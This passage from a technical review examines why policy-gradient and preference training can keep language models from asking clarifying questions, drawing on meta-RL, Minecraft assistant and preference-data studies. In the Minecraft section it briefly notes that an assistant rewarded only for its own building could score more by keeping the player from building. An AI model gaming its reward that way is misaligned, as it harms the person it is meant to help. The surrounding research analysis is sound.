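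This does not explain the delay in the Cambridge example, where guesses are right half the time and rewards vary widely. It matters more when guessing almost always fails. If the user could mean any of 1,000 files and the model rarely asks which, nearly every rollout scores zero. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which partly compensates for small differences between scores but doesn't help when all the scores are equal.

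Razin and colleagues tested two older language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many inputs had poor rewards that barely varied, and reinforcement learning did little to improve those rewards. Raising the learning rate or adding an entropy bonus was not enough. A short phase of supervised training first worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

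Examples of good questions could help in the same way, by making questions common enough to appear in the rollouts. In the Cambridge example, raising the starting rate from 0.01 to 0.1 removes about 90% of the delay. But the examples help only if they change what the model does, and with the examples that Li, Wu and Meng used, the model still asked no questions in their test.

The same problem affects learned rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank replies accurately and still make training slow if it gives them nearly equal scores. A reward model that always scored a necessary question just above a confident guess would rank the two correctly but make training slow in this way.

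### Noise and shared credit

The longer a task continues after the question, the more other things affect the score. Suppose a report on the right office is good enough only 30% of the time because the model makes other mistakes. Guessing then scores 0.15 on average. Asking and using the reply perfectly scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the benefit of asking shrinks from 0.4 to 0.05. To distinguish this benefit from chance at two standard errors, we would need about 340 rollouts with a question, or 34,000 in total if the model asks 1% of the time. If the report were good enough less than 20% of the time, asking would lower the average score. Training may therefore have to improve the rest of the model's work before it can reward questions.

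Giving every token the same advantage adds noise but does not by itself bias the average update. GRPO often also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If rollouts with a question are twice as long as the others, this roughly halves the push towards asking while questions are rare. The push is still in the right direction unless length also depends on success.

PPO can credit a question separately through its value function, but a common shortcut can prevent this. A simulation stores which office the user means, and designers may give this fact to the value function to improve its predictions. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero, 2021) shows that a value function based only on the hidden facts can bias the policy gradient. In our case, the value function receives "Massachusetts" as input both before and after the user replies, so its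 prediction doesn't rise when the reply arrives, and the question gets no credit at that point. Giving the value function the conversation as well as the hidden fact avoids the problem.

PPO usually also has a setting, $\lambda$, that gives less weight to later results and uses the value function's estimates in their place. With $\lambda=0.95$, an unexpected result 100 tokens later keeps only about 0.6% of its weight. This does little harm if the value function predicts the benefit as soon as the user replies. If it doesn't, the question loses almost all its credit, and the gradient estimate is biased.

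### Discounts, penalties and the starting model

Some training choices make asking a question less rewarding, so even a perfect learner would ask less. By the definitions used here, these choices are failures of the training objective if asking would still have been better for the user.

Discounting is one such choice. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, asking in the Cambridge example is no longer worthwhile if it delays the report by about 60 steps. This hardly matters if each step is a whole turn, but it could if each step is a token. GRPO in its usual form avoids the issue because it gives every token the same credit.

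Penalties for length or extra turns work like the 0.1 we already subtract for each question. If a length penalty subtracts another 0.05, the model has to use replies correctly 65% of the time before asking increases its expected reward. Starting from $p=0.1$, training with the exact gradient then takes about 28 time units to reach that point instead of 17. A small penalty can therefore slow learning noticeably even when it leaves the best policy unchanged.

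Many training methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. GRPO, as Li, Wu and Meng use it, subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model. If we apply such a penalty to the single decision to ask, the best chance of asking satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

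where $p_0$ is the starting chance and $\Delta$ is how much more asking earns than guessing. Suppose the model uses replies perfectly, so $\Delta=0.4$, and starts at $p_0=0.01$. With $\beta=0.1$, it should ask only 36% of the time, while with $\beta=0.05$ it should ask 97% of the time. The penalty can also protect questions. If the starting model often asks but handles replies badly, the penalty slows the loss of asking while the model learns to use the answers.

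### Value-based learning

Value-based methods are another kind of model-free learning. They estimate how much each action will eventually earn and then mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. The best-known, Q-learning, updates its estimate for an action towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of taking action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$. The table compares how the various obstacles affect it.

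| Obstacle | Would a perfect learner also ask less? | Does it affect Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy uses answers badly | No | Less |
| Few or no sampled questions | No | Yes, unless it explores |
| Small updates to rare actions | No | Not in the same form |
| Interference between tasks | No | Less, with varied data |
| Noise from later steps | No | Yes |
| One advantage for the whole rollout | No | No |
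| Discounting | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties for questions or length | Yes | Yes |
| Pull towards the starting model | Yes | Only if the designer adds it |

The main difference is the maximum in Q-learning's formula. Once Q-learning's estimates rank the right report above the wrong one after a reply, the method values the question as if the agent would always write the right report. Asking is then worth almost 0.9, even if the agent still often chooses at random. A policy gradient doesn't favour asking until the model uses replies correctly more than 60% of the time. Value-based methods that estimate the results of their current behaviour, such as SARSA, lose much of this benefit.

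Q-learning can also learn from rollouts that another policy produced, including ones in which a program forced the agent to ask. This makes it easier to supply questions that the agent would seldom ask on its own. But its estimates are uninformative until the rollouts include each report after each reply, and an agent that never asks produces no such rollouts. With many possible questions and replies, random exploration would rarely find a useful combination.

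Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms designed to explore can solve their chain problem with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the chain's length. Unlike model-free methods, the classic examples, E³ and R-MAX, build a model of the environment and use it to direct the agent to situations it has little data on. The chain is therefore not inherently hard to learn, and an agent can avoid the delay by planning its exploration.

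## Experiments with agents that do not use language

The examples in the previous section show how policy-gradient training could fail to teach a model to ask, but not whether such failures are common. Researchers can look for them in agents that play small games, where the best policy is often known. Most of these agents begin as untrained networks, so they must learn both how to get information and how to use it.

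### Learning to explore

Many of the experiments use meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can handle a new one quickly. A robot cook might train in a hundred kitchens and then have to make dinner in one it has never seen. In the standard method, RL², the agent is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of what has happened so far. The agent is trained only to increase the reward it collects in each new task, with no bonus for exploring. Researchers call this end-to-end training, because the agent has to learn from the same reward both to find the ingredients and to cook them.

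End-to-end training can teach an agent to give up immediate reward for information and then use that information. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a game with eleven slot-machine arms. Nine give a reward of 1 and one gives 5, and the position of the best arm changes from episode to episode. The eleventh arm always gives 1 or less, but its reward reveals the best arm, so that 0.2 means arm 2. Pulling it first earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once, then kept pulling the arm it had identified.

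### The chicken-and-egg problem

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* that end-to-end training often gets stuck in what they call a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot cook gains from finding the ingredients only if it can already cook with them, but it can practise cooking only if it finds them. If it opens the right fridge and then ruins the dish, training makes it less likely to open that fridge again. The same problem occurred in the two-office example, where a model that ignored replies learned to ask less.

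A simple example shows the problem in an agent that takes one exploratory action and then one that can earn a reward. Only one exploratory action is informative, and it reveals which later action earns a reward of 1. At first, the agent gives the informative action a low value because it hasn't yet learned what to do after each possible answer. It therefore takes that action only when choosing at random. With eight exploratory actions and one random choice in ten, this happens about once in 80 episodes. If there are eight possible answers, the agent sees each one about once in 640 episodes. This agent learns by Q-learning, so the problem is not specific to policy gradients.

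The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, DREAM, trains the agent to explore and to do the task on separate objectives. It relies on a label for each training task, such as a number for each kitchen. One policy learns to do the task with a hint derived from the label, so it can learn to cook in kitchen 12 without first searching the fridges. A penalty on the amount of information in the hint removes anything that doesn't help with cooking, such as the colour of the walls. A second policy learns to explore, and its reward at each step is

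$$r_t=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\log\frac{q(z\mid\tau_{t+1})}{q(z\mid\tau_t)}\Big]-c.$$

Here $z$ is the hint, $\tau_t$ is everything the explorer has seen by step $t$, and $c$ is a small penalty for each step. Another network, the decoder, predicts the hint from $\tau_t$, and $q(z\mid\tau_t)$ is the probability it assigns to the correct hint. In a new kitchen, where the label doesn't help, the decoder's guess replaces the hint.

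In the Cambridge case, the hint would be the office. Asking "Which Cambridge?" raises the hint's probability from 0.5 to 1, which earns 1 bit minus $c$, even if the model can't yet write a decent report. Asking about the department earns nothing, because the department isn't in the hint. DREAM thus rewards information gain only about things that affect task performance. Liu and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises both objectives also earns the highest possible task reward, provided that the networks are flexible enough, there are enough training tasks and exploration lasts long enough.

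The experiments used tasks where the agent has one attempt to explore and one that counts. In a grid world, four coloured buses lead to four possible goals, and the agent has to find out which bus goes where. One version adds grey buses that lead nowhere useful, and another has a map that shows every destination. In a cooking task, the agent has to find out what each fridge contains. In a 3D room, it must walk round a barrier to read a sign with the colour of the object to collect. It gets a reward of 1 for collecting the right object and −1 for a wrong one.

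DREAM learned the best policy in both bus tasks and came close to it in the cooking task. Two end-to-end methods, a variant of RL² and IMPORT, did no better in the bus tasks than an agent that never explored. In the cooking task, the RL² variant opened the fridges only some of the time and scored 3.8 times lower than DREAM. In the 3D room, only DREAM learned to read the sign. The end-to-end agents stayed away from all the objects and scored about 0, which is the best an agent can do without reading the sign, because guessing among three equally likely colours loses a third of a point on average.

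These are learning failures, because only the second attempt counted and the agents gave up nothing by exploring during the first. By Good's theorem, an ideal agent would not have expected to do worse by exploring. DREAM had the advantage of task labels, but IMPORT also used them in training. IMPORT could cook when it had the label, but failed without it.

Without the penalty on the hint's contents, DREAM wasted its exploration on the grey buses and scored poorly. This is the same weakness of information gain that we saw with the eight departments.

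However, Liu and colleagues designed these tasks to require exploration. They thought existing benchmarks required too little, because an agent could do well by trying each behaviour in turn. They also averaged only three training runs per method. They report the bus results after a million steps, so we don't know whether the end-to-end agents would have recovered with much more training.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) also trains separate policies for exploring and for collecting rewards. In one example, the agent searches a dark room where it can see only the places it has already visited. The exploring policy finds a new reward on its fifth attempt, and that reward is then visible to the collecting policy.

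### Paying for an answer and wasting it

A less drastic remedy keeps the policy gradient for choosing actions but trains the agent's memory by prediction. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, use a recurrent network that compresses the history into a short summary. This network learns by predicting the next observation and reward, so it can learn at every step, however badly the agent acts. A second, smaller network chooses actions from the summary and learns by policy gradient. Kuo and colleagues compared this agent with an RL² agent of matching design that learns only from reward.

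One of their tasks, the "oracle bandit", is almost the same as the 2016 game with eleven arms. Each episode lasts six pulls. Without discounting, the best policy earns 0.55 from the oracle arm and 5 from each of the other five pulls, or 25.55 in total. An agent that skips the oracle and tries the ordinary arms one by one until it finds the best earns 14.4 on average.

Only the agent with predictive training learned the best policy. The plain RL² agent learned to pull the oracle arm first, but it didn't consistently switch to the arm that the oracle arm's payout identified.

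A short calculation helps to explain why the agent kept consulting the oracle even though it used the information badly. An agent that pulls ordinary arms at random earns 8.4 over six pulls. If it consults the oracle first and then chooses the best arm a fraction $u$ of the time, it earns $5.55+20u$, which is more than 8.4 once $u$ is above 0.14. Choosing at random gives $u=0.1$, so the agent needs only about 5% of the possible improvement over chance before consulting the oracle increases its earnings, compared with 20% in the two-office example. It also gets plenty of practice, because an agent that acts at random pulls the oracle arm at least once in 44% of episodes.

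It's less clear why the plain agent failed when the 2016 agent succeeded. Kuo and colleagues say that the earlier game gave the answer in a more structured format, while theirs gives only a number such as 0.3. But *Learning to reinforcement learn* describes the same payouts as theirs, so other details of the training may also have mattered.

Kuo and colleagues also used the tiger problem, in which an agent can listen before choosing a door. Both agents came close to the best possible score when the tiger stayed put, and when it sometimes moved but listening was 80% accurate. When the tiger sometimes moved and listening was 70% accurate, only the predictive agent came close. In that version, the agent has to combine several unreliable sounds before the tiger moves again.

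In a further test, the researchers took agents trained with a moving tiger and 70% listening accuracy and raised the accuracy to 80% without retraining them. The predictive agent scored −15.9 and the plain one −25.6. Listening loses 1 point each time, episodes last 30 to 40 steps, and the paper uses a discount factor of 0.95. If these scores are discounted, an agent that only listened would score between about −16 and −17, so the plain agent would have done better if it had never opened a door. This suggests that it opened doors with too little information.

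In the simpler tasks, both agents behaved almost perfectly, but the predictive agent's summary corresponded more closely to the correct belief. An agent can therefore act well without representing its uncertainty accurately, at least in easy tasks. Letting the policy gradient adjust the summary as well did not improve it, so the benefit seems to have come from prediction. The extra networks made training 30–40% slower.

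### A building assistant that stopped building

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger problem. In their version of Minecraft, the assistant has to help a player build a house without seeing the player's plan. It can watch the player, move around, and place or break blocks, but it can't ask questions. The experiment is therefore more about tentative moves and learning from observation than about questions.

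The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, with more than 20,000 possible actions and more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 if it takes the building further away. The player and the assistant share the total. The assistant trains with a simulated player that imitates recordings of five people. The table shows the average results on houses that the assistant did not see in training.

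| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an extra signal for choosing the right block | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
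| AssistanceZero without search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, so the difficulty came from not knowing the goal. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, an untrained assistant places most of its blocks wrongly, and the clearest early signal is that building loses points. If 20% of its blocks are right, for example, each block loses 0.6 points on average. Doing nothing loses none, so PPO learns to do nothing and then gets little practice at placing the right blocks.

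Other features of the game make the signal noisier. The shared reward also depends on the player's actions, which the assistant can hardly control. Even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong, and an episode can last 1,500 steps.

Placing a wrong block can be useful, because the player may break it and so reveal what they want. Breaking it also recovers the lost point. But the discount factor is 0.95 per step, so a point recovered 20 steps later counts for only 0.36, and any later benefit from what the assistant learned counts for even less. AssistanceZero had the same discount factor, so discounting can't explain why it did better. But discounting may have given assistants trained with either method little incentive to place blocks just to see how the player would react.

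Laidlaw and colleagues tried several ways to improve PPO's results. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes some of the noise, but they point out that the assistant could then earn more reward by keeping the player from building. They also added a signal that taught the assistant which type of block belonged in a given place. Even with both changes, the assistant built only 7.2% of the house.

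AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. Its network learns to predict both the house and the player's next action. During training, it runs 100 simulations before each move, in which it tries out sequences of its own actions and the player's likely responses. It estimates the reward of a move by averaging over the houses it considers possible:

$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_\theta \hat p(\theta\mid h')\,R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta).$$

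Here $s$ is the current state of the building, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the player and the assistant, $h$ is the history before these actions and $h'$ the history after them. $\hat p(\theta\mid h')$ is the predicted probability of house $\theta$. If a position has a 70% chance of needing stone and should otherwise be empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network then learns to imitate the moves the search selects. PPO would instead receive a reward of 1 or −1 for the same move, mixed with the rewards for all later actions, and would need many samples to estimate the average of 0.4.

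AssistanceZero can also learn to predict houses while it does nothing, because what the player builds provides evidence and the training data contains the correct plan. It can therefore learn to use information before it learns to seek it. A model that needs to ask clarifying questions may not have this advantage, since it usually gets a reply only if it asks.

AssistanceZero performed just as well when tested without search (last row of the table), so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation at test time. The search had already improved the policy during training. In principle, the search can also account for the value of the information a move reveals, because it updates its predictions after each simulated response. But the study doesn't measure how often the assistant made a move for that reason.

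When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the best PPO assistant to also predict the house, its share of the building fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Goal prediction seems to have helped only when combined with planning during training. AssistanceZero also needed a memory and built nothing useful without one. PPO did no better with a memory than without, so it apparently never learned to use it.

AssistanceZero trained for 500 rounds and PPO for 300, with the same amount of new experience in each round, and AssistanceZero also reused older experience. This could explain some of the difference in their results. But an assistant that has settled on doing nothing would probably not recover with two thirds more of the same training.

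Laidlaw and colleagues also tested AssistanceZero with 16 real players, after retraining it with a simulated player that built at a more human speed. After a practice round, each participant built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert, in varying order. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them, so it could learn something about what a real player wanted from corrections to its mistakes. This part of the study did not include a PPO assistant, so the comparison with PPO comes only from simulated players.

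### Model-free agents that explore well

In other tasks, ordinary model-free training works well. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent agents by policy gradient on games with two slot-machine arms. An agent has 20 pulls and doesn't know how well either arm pays. Researchers can calculate the best possible policy, which weighs the value of learning more about an arm against the likely reward from the arm that looks better so far. The trained agents earned almost exactly as much as this policy, and all the training runs converged on it.

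These agents do sacrifice reward for information. Suppose one arm has paid 1 on two of three pulls and the agent hasn't tried the other. If every payout rate was equally likely at the start, the expected payout is 0.6 for the first arm and 0.5 for the second. Trying the second arm therefore loses 0.1 on average, the same as our usual penalty for a question. But the pull may also pay out immediately, and an agent that acts at random tries both arms anyway. To use the result, it only has to pull the better arm again.

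Mikulik and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the network can represent the best policy and training converges to it. They note that either condition may fail in more complex tasks.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) similarly found that agents trained only to collect reward learned to explore in slot-machine games and grid worlds. The exploration disappeared if the agent had no memory or if past experience no longer helped with later choices. In both cases, the agent could not benefit from what it learned, much like a language model that receives only single-turn requests.

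*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) provides the broadest contrary evidence. Earlier researchers had often found that recurrent model-free agents did worse than methods designed for hidden information. Ni and colleagues argue that many of these agents were badly built. With better design choices, such as separate memories for the policy and the value function, their agents learned faster and scored higher than specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

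One of those environments, Key-to-Door, tests whether an agent can learn to pick up a key when the reward for opening a door with it comes much later. The well-tuned agent solved this task and a second one with delayed rewards, using about a hundredth of the experience that a specialised method needed. A long delay therefore does not by itself prevent model-free learning.

Ni and colleagues' results show that model-free learning can handle hidden facts, but they are weaker evidence about PPO or about information that an agent has to seek out, such as the answer to a clarifying question. Most of the 21 environments simulate a robot from which some fact is hidden, such as its speed, the direction in which it should run, or its own density and friction. A robot can work out its speed from two successive positions, so it gets the information just by moving. The best agents used TD3 and SAC, which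 learn value estimates from stored experience, including rollouts from older versions of the policy. These generally did better than policy-gradient methods such as PPO, though there were exceptions.

### Which tasks cause trouble

The table compares the tasks by how an agent gets the information and what it must do to benefit from it. The last column gives the result for model-free agents trained on the task reward alone.

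| Task | Source of information | Skill needed to use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two slot-machine arms | Every pull | Pulling the better arm again | Close to the best possible |
| Robots with hidden speed or friction | Ordinary movement | Adjusting the movement | Usually good |
| Eleven arms, 2016 | One low-paying pull | Matching a number to an arm | Best possible |
| Eleven arms, 2025 | One low-paying pull | Matching a number to an arm | Pays for the answer but uses it inconsistently |
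| Moving tiger, 70% accuracy | Repeated listening | Combining unreliable, ageing evidence | Below the best possible |
| Buses, map, fridges and sign | A separate search | Carrying out a task based on what it found | Little or no useful exploration |
| Minecraft house | The player's actions and corrections | Predicting a complex plan | Builds almost nothing |

Whether gathering information reduced reward does not explain which agents succeeded. Agents in the 2016 game learned to gather information despite losing reward for it, while the end-to-end agents in DREAM's tasks failed even though exploring carried no penalty.

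A better explanation is how much an unskilled agent gains from information it finds by chance. An agent that finds a good slot-machine arm can benefit by pulling it once more, but an agent that reads the sign in the 3D room gains nothing until it can also find and collect the right object. The agent in the 3D room is also much less likely to walk round the barrier by chance than a slot-machine agent is to pull a particular arm, so it gets little practice.

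The reward for acting on a bad guess also affects what an agent learns. In the Minecraft game and the 3D room, an agent that acts without enough information gets a lower reward than one that does nothing, so training can teach it to stay inactive before it has learned to use information. If a language model gets no reward for leaving a request unanswered, even a poor guess does better than no answer, so early training could instead teach it to guess without asking.

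A pretrained language model is also better able to use an answer at the start of training than the networks in these experiments. If it is told that the user means Massachusetts, it can usually write about the right office without further training, so asking can increase its reward from the start if it ever asks. The chicken-and-egg problem should be more serious when the answer is hard to use, as it was for the coding agents that understood a client's requirement but failed to carry it out.

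## Training on human preferences between single replies

Unless the training reward covers what happens after a question, a model's ability to use the user's answer doesn't help it learn to ask. In standard preference training, the reward doesn't cover this because raters judge single replies. For example, they might compare "Which Cambridge?" with a finished report before anyone has answered the question.

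### How a majority of raters can teach a model not to ask

Suppose again that the user is equally likely to mean either office, so that guessing earns 0.5 on average and asking earns 0.9. Raters see a complete report on the English office next to the question "Which Cambridge?", and 60% of them prefer the report because it looks more helpful. The usual reward model, called Bradley–Terry, gives each reply a score $r$ that satisfies

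$$\Pr(\text{report preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{report}}-r_{\text{question}})}}.$$

To match the raters, the reward model has to score the report 0.41 higher than the question. A policy that perfectly optimises this score never asks, even though asking would be better for the user. This report defines that as an objective failure.

Even if raters only modestly favour replies that don't ask, a model that starts out asking half the time should end up asking 1.7% of the time when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is set at $\beta=0.1$.

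Raters can favour an immediate report over a clarifying question even when they foresee the whole conversation rather than just the next reply. Suppose that 60% of users who write "the Cambridge office" mean the English one, and that each rater knows which office the user has in mind. When the user means England, a report that assumes the English office is worth 1 and asking first is worth 0.9, so the rater prefers the report. When the user means Massachusetts, the same report is worth nothing and the rater prefers the question. The report again wins 60% of the votes, even though it earns 0.6 on average and asking earns 0.9, because the votes don't record that it wins by only 0.1 and loses by 0.9.

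Disagreements of this kind are common in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of replies. On 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In a sample of these disagreements, about a fifth involved a vague prompt and two replies based on different but reasonable readings of it. Standard reward models nevertheless scored one reply above the other by about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

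### Questions before and after preference training

These examples show what a perfect optimiser would do with such votes. To see what training does in practice, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues measured how often models check that they have understood someone in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). They took human conversations from emotional support, teaching and persuasion, and had a model write the next message at each point where the supporter, teacher or persuader had spoken. GPT-4 then labelled the clarifications and follow-up questions in both the human and the model messages. As in the chat logs discussed earlier, a clarifying question in the sense used here can fall under either label.

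In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked for clarification in 3.1% of messages and asked follow-up questions in 27.9%. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, never asked for clarification and asked follow-up questions in 10.8%. An older-style version of GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 29.4%, about as often as the human supporters. This suggests that training made a difference, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about the two versions to show which part of the training was responsible.

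Shaikh and colleagues therefore turned to open models, including several versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Some versions used PPO, and others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to make preferred replies more likely than rejected ones, without rollouts or a separate reward model. Both came after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Agreement in the table measures whether the model asked at the same points as the human supporter, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

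| Messages written by | Clarifications | Agreement on clarifications | Follow-ups | Agreement on follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 3.0% | 0.14 | 15.6% | 0.18 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.2% | 0.14 | 15.2% | 0.19 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 2.1% | 0.05 | 11.2% | 0.12 |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 2.6% | 0.07 | 12.1% | 0.13 |

Preference training reduced follow-up questions by a fifth to a quarter but hardly changed the number of clarifications, which rose slightly with PPO. The test covered about 1,100 messages, so the difference between 2.2% and 2.6% is about four questions. The models' questions also matched the humans' less well after training, and this change was clearer. For comparison, two professional counsellors who replied to the same 50 conversations had an agreement of 0.48 on clarifications, though this figure is based on a handful of questions.

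A second experiment tracked Mistral 7B during DPO training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic preferences. Agreement with humans declined as training went on, for both clarifications and follow-ups. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the dataset's preferred replies and 18.4% of its rejected ones, so replies with a question won about 43% of their comparisons. This disadvantage is mild, and some of it may reflect other faults in those replies, but the example above shows how strongly training can amplify a small majority.

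### Answering and hedging

A model can respond to uncertainty by covering several possibilities instead of asking a question. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, call this hedging. They used a language model to classify 600 requests that people had sent to chatbots, and found that 142 lacked something important. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly or hedged, and seldom asked a short question.

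They then tested the effect on film recommendations, with a simulated user who revealed preferences only when asked. A recommendation's score was the share of four preferences that it met. A first reply that asked a question scored zero because it recommended no film. After one more turn, which a rater who stopped at the first reply would not see, the conversations that began with a question scored higher than those that began with an answer, especially when the original request had left out nearly everything.

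Herlihy and colleagues suggest two reasons why preference training might produce this behaviour. Raters judge single replies, so they seldom see what a question leads to. Raters may also want something different from what users want. A rater who isn't looking for a film may be impressed by a long list of suggestions that a user would find tiresome. The researchers present this as a conjecture and trained no model to test it. Their experiments do show that GPT-4 was able to ask questions. Instructing it to ask about important missing facts changed its behaviour considerably and improved its recommendations for vague requests, while instructing it to consider whether it had enough information made little difference.

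Automated judges also favour hedging. In *Diverging Preferences*, a language model scored replies to vague prompts out of 10, averaging 8.48 for replies that covered several interpretations and 6.94 for those that asked for clarification. The paper also examined six vague prompts from WildBench, a benchmark scored by language models, to which one tested model had responded with a question. The question lost on five of them. Developers who use such judges to produce training labels would teach models to hedge, even on tasks such as long reports, where covering every interpretation is impractical.

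### Labels that take the next turn into account

If raters judge conversations too early, letting the conversation continue before anyone judges it should help. Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), using short factual questions, many of which have different answers depending on what the person means. For each expected answer, they simulated one user, who replied to the model's clarifying question. The model then answered each user, and the clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. They scored direct answers the same way and preferred them in a tie, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask needlessly.

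This method changes both how raters' judgements combine and how far ahead raters look. In the example with far-sighted raters, a report on England satisfies 60% of users and a question can satisfy all of them, so the question now wins.

The main experiment compared ways of choosing between clarifying questions. Models first learned to ask from examples, then trained with DPO on ranked candidate questions. The candidates were the same in each case, but the ranking came either from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-reply preferences or from the simulated outcomes. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses expected answers or gives wrong ones.

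| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Examples of clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Examples, then single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Examples, then simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one turn further ahead therefore produced better questions with the same algorithm and candidates. But the models in the last three rows always ask, so those rows can't show whether single-reply preferences make a model ask less often.

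Another set of models could either ask or answer. After training on simulated outcomes, Llama 2 asked a clarifying question on 56% of the test questions, up from 12% after supervised examples alone. Llama 3 rose from 40% to 57% and Gemma from 43% to 61%, and all three gave better answers. The labels taught the models to ask more, but no matching run used single-reply labels to decide between asking and answering, which is the most important comparison for the argument. Llama 2's choices of when to ask were also little better than random. They matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random.

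The simulated users also gave unusually useful replies, because they already knew the answer. Even on questions with only one accepted answer, always asking a clarifying question raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang, Knox and Choi removed replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still contain hints that a real person who didn't know the answer could not have given.

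### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations about writing documents, programming and mathematics. Their reward for a reply is its expected effect on the rest of the conversation,

$$\text{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big],$$

where $m$ is the reply, $h$ the conversation so far, $g$ what the user wants and $f$ a possible continuation. To estimate it, a language model plays the user for up to a fixed number of further turns. The conversation's score $R^*$ adds a measure of the final result, such as whether the code passes its tests, to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length.

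In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code, but silently converts everything to lower case and removes common words. The other asks how the user wants the text handled. A language model rated the code as more helpful. A test of the immediate result gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question included no code. When the score included two or three simulated turns, it was much higher for the question than for the code.

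The researchers then used different rewards to train models to edit documents. Rewards that covered future turns led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher engagement than a reward with the same components that covered only the current reply. Of the comparisons so far, this one comes closest to changing only the horizon, and it supports the claim that the training objective caused the problem. However, the experiment didn't measure clarifying questions, and it used a simulated user in both training and testing.

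A separate test measured how often the models asked for clarification on questions about short passages. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked on 16% of ambiguous questions and 10% of clear ones. CollabLLM, trained only on programming conversations, asked on 53% of ambiguous questions and 28% of clear ones. The gap widened from about 7 to 25 percentage points, so CollabLLM learned something about when to ask, but it also asked needlessly almost three times as often.

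In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with CollabLLM, the starting model, or the starting model with an instruction to ask questions. CollabLLM users were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the starting model and finished 10.4% sooner. They finished 15.6% sooner than users of the instructed model. One participant complained that the instructed model kept asking the same questions, though another said that CollabLLM had asked for information it already had. The study can't show that the longer horizon made CollabLLM users more satisfied or faster, because nobody used a version trained on single-reply rewards.

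Two methods from 2024 train models to ask clarifying questions without needing a policy gradient. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes ACT, by Chen and colleagues, as using DPO on pairs that contrast asking with answering, in data where only some turns need a question. STaR-GATE, by Andukuri and colleagues, generates questions, keeps those that make a good final response more likely, and fine-tunes the model on them.

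### Horizon, dislike or earlier examples

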